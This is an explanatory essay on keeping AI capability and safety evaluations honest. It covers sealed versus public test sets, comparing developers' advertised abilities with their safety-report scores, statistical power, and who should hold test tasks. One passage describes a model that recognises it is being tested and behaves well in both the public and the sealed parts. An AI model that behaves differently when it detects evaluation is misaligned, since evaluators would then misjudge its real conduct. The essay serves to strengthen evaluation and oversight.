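The public and private parts contain the same type of task, so practising that type raises both scores. If practice on short programming puzzles adds 10 points to each, the gap stays the same and both scores are too high. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, public and private results agreed closely across 47 model configurations (correlation of about 0.97). That is good evidence that the models had not memorised the public questions, but it can't show whether they had practised on questions of the same kind. To find out, the evaluator needs to add tasks in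 a different format or give every model the same extra training.

The comparison also fails if the model recognises both parts as tests and behaves equally well in both. A leak can make this more likely even if it includes no answers because, as *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out, a model with information about a benchmark can recognise it. When testing behaviour, the evaluator has to compare the sealed results with real use, for example by replaying real conversations.

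### Comparing what developers advertise with what they report

For a second check, which needs no secret tasks, the evaluator compares the ability a developer advertises in a domain with the ability it reports there for safety purposes. Lenders similarly compare the income on a loan application with the income on a tax return. A developer could understate its ability in both places, but it would then lose customers.

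In its system card of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 78% of 41 real debugging problems from the company's own research. This score was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for a "High" ability in AI self-improvement. Days later, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

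The two statements can both be true. An intern works under direction, and the announcement described a system, which may do more than a single model can alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning. In November OpenAI decided that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach the High level, according to thezvi. The September comparison still deserved a follow-up question, especially since outsiders don't always test for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that this was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 report without an external evaluator.

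In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reported a 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer. Yet the new model's results on the High-level biology safety tests slipped slightly. This contrast may mean nothing, because computer work and laboratory troubleshooting are different skills, but it gives evaluators something specific to investigate.

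There are several innocent reasons for a difference:

- **Refusals.** On 60 questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but 90% if refusals count as correct. The threshold was 80%, so the treatment of refusals decided which side it fell on. OpenAI published both figures.
- **Number of attempts.** Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing several attempts, according to Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.
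- **Tools and effort.** Stein-Perlman also notes that Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research tasks where METR had got 0.51. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable.
- **Contamination.** The advertised score may be the wrong one, if it comes from a public test that the model has partly memorised.
- **Different versions.** The safety team may have tested an earlier snapshot, or a version without the product's safeguards.

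The safety score can be too low even when the reason is innocent. The evaluator should run the same sealed tasks twice, once with the set-up from the safety report and once with the tools and number of attempts behind the advertised score. Suppose that, of 300 tasks, the model solves 54 only with the second set-up and 24 only with the first. The second score is then 10 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2.9, and the release decision should use the higher score.

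### Cost and small samples

The plan can detect only large problems. With 400 and 300 tasks, the evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing a true gap only if it is at least about 9 points. A true gap of 4 points would go unnoticed about three quarters of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 5,000 tasks. Rare failures are even harder to detect. A model that misbehaves in none of the 300 sealed tasks could still misbehave in up to 1% of similar cases.

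If each task costs $500 to write and check (an invented figure), the original set costs $500,000 and each new sealed part costs $150,000. An evaluator with less money would do better to drop the separate ranking part than to shrink the sealed part, because with only 100 sealed tasks the standard error of the gap would be 4.8 points, and a gap of 8 points would be weak evidence.

Several developers can share the cost of testing if one organisation tests all their models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers give their private tests to independent organisations, which would also run them on other companies' models. Such an organisation should be able to keep operating if it loses any one funder, and AI companies should have no seats on its board.

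### Who should hold the sealed tasks

Having the developer hold the test tasks is the cheapest option, and the developer can keep them out of training if it wants to. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so the model could not have trained on them. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for this, and the company benefits if the model passes.

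Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside organisations holding the tests depend on developers for access, so they have to stay on good terms with them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this, partly because a holder that also sells advice could favour its clients. Their best precedent is the US standards agency NIST, which tests face-recognition software on data that no vendor sees, often keeps the data secret afterwards, and publishes the results.

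*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a method Google tried in August 2026 to keep questions from leaking during tests of a closed model. A Gemini Flash Lite model answered confidential questions inside a protected computing environment, where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This was a pilot on Google's own cloud, and hiding the questions doesn't stop a model from recognising a test.

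A public body or an independent organisation with several funders is the best choice to run the tests for release decisions, and it should have a guaranteed right to test the final version. It should use protected computing where it can and have outside experts check the tasks for faults. The developer can keep the 400 development tasks, since a false score on them mostly harms its own work.
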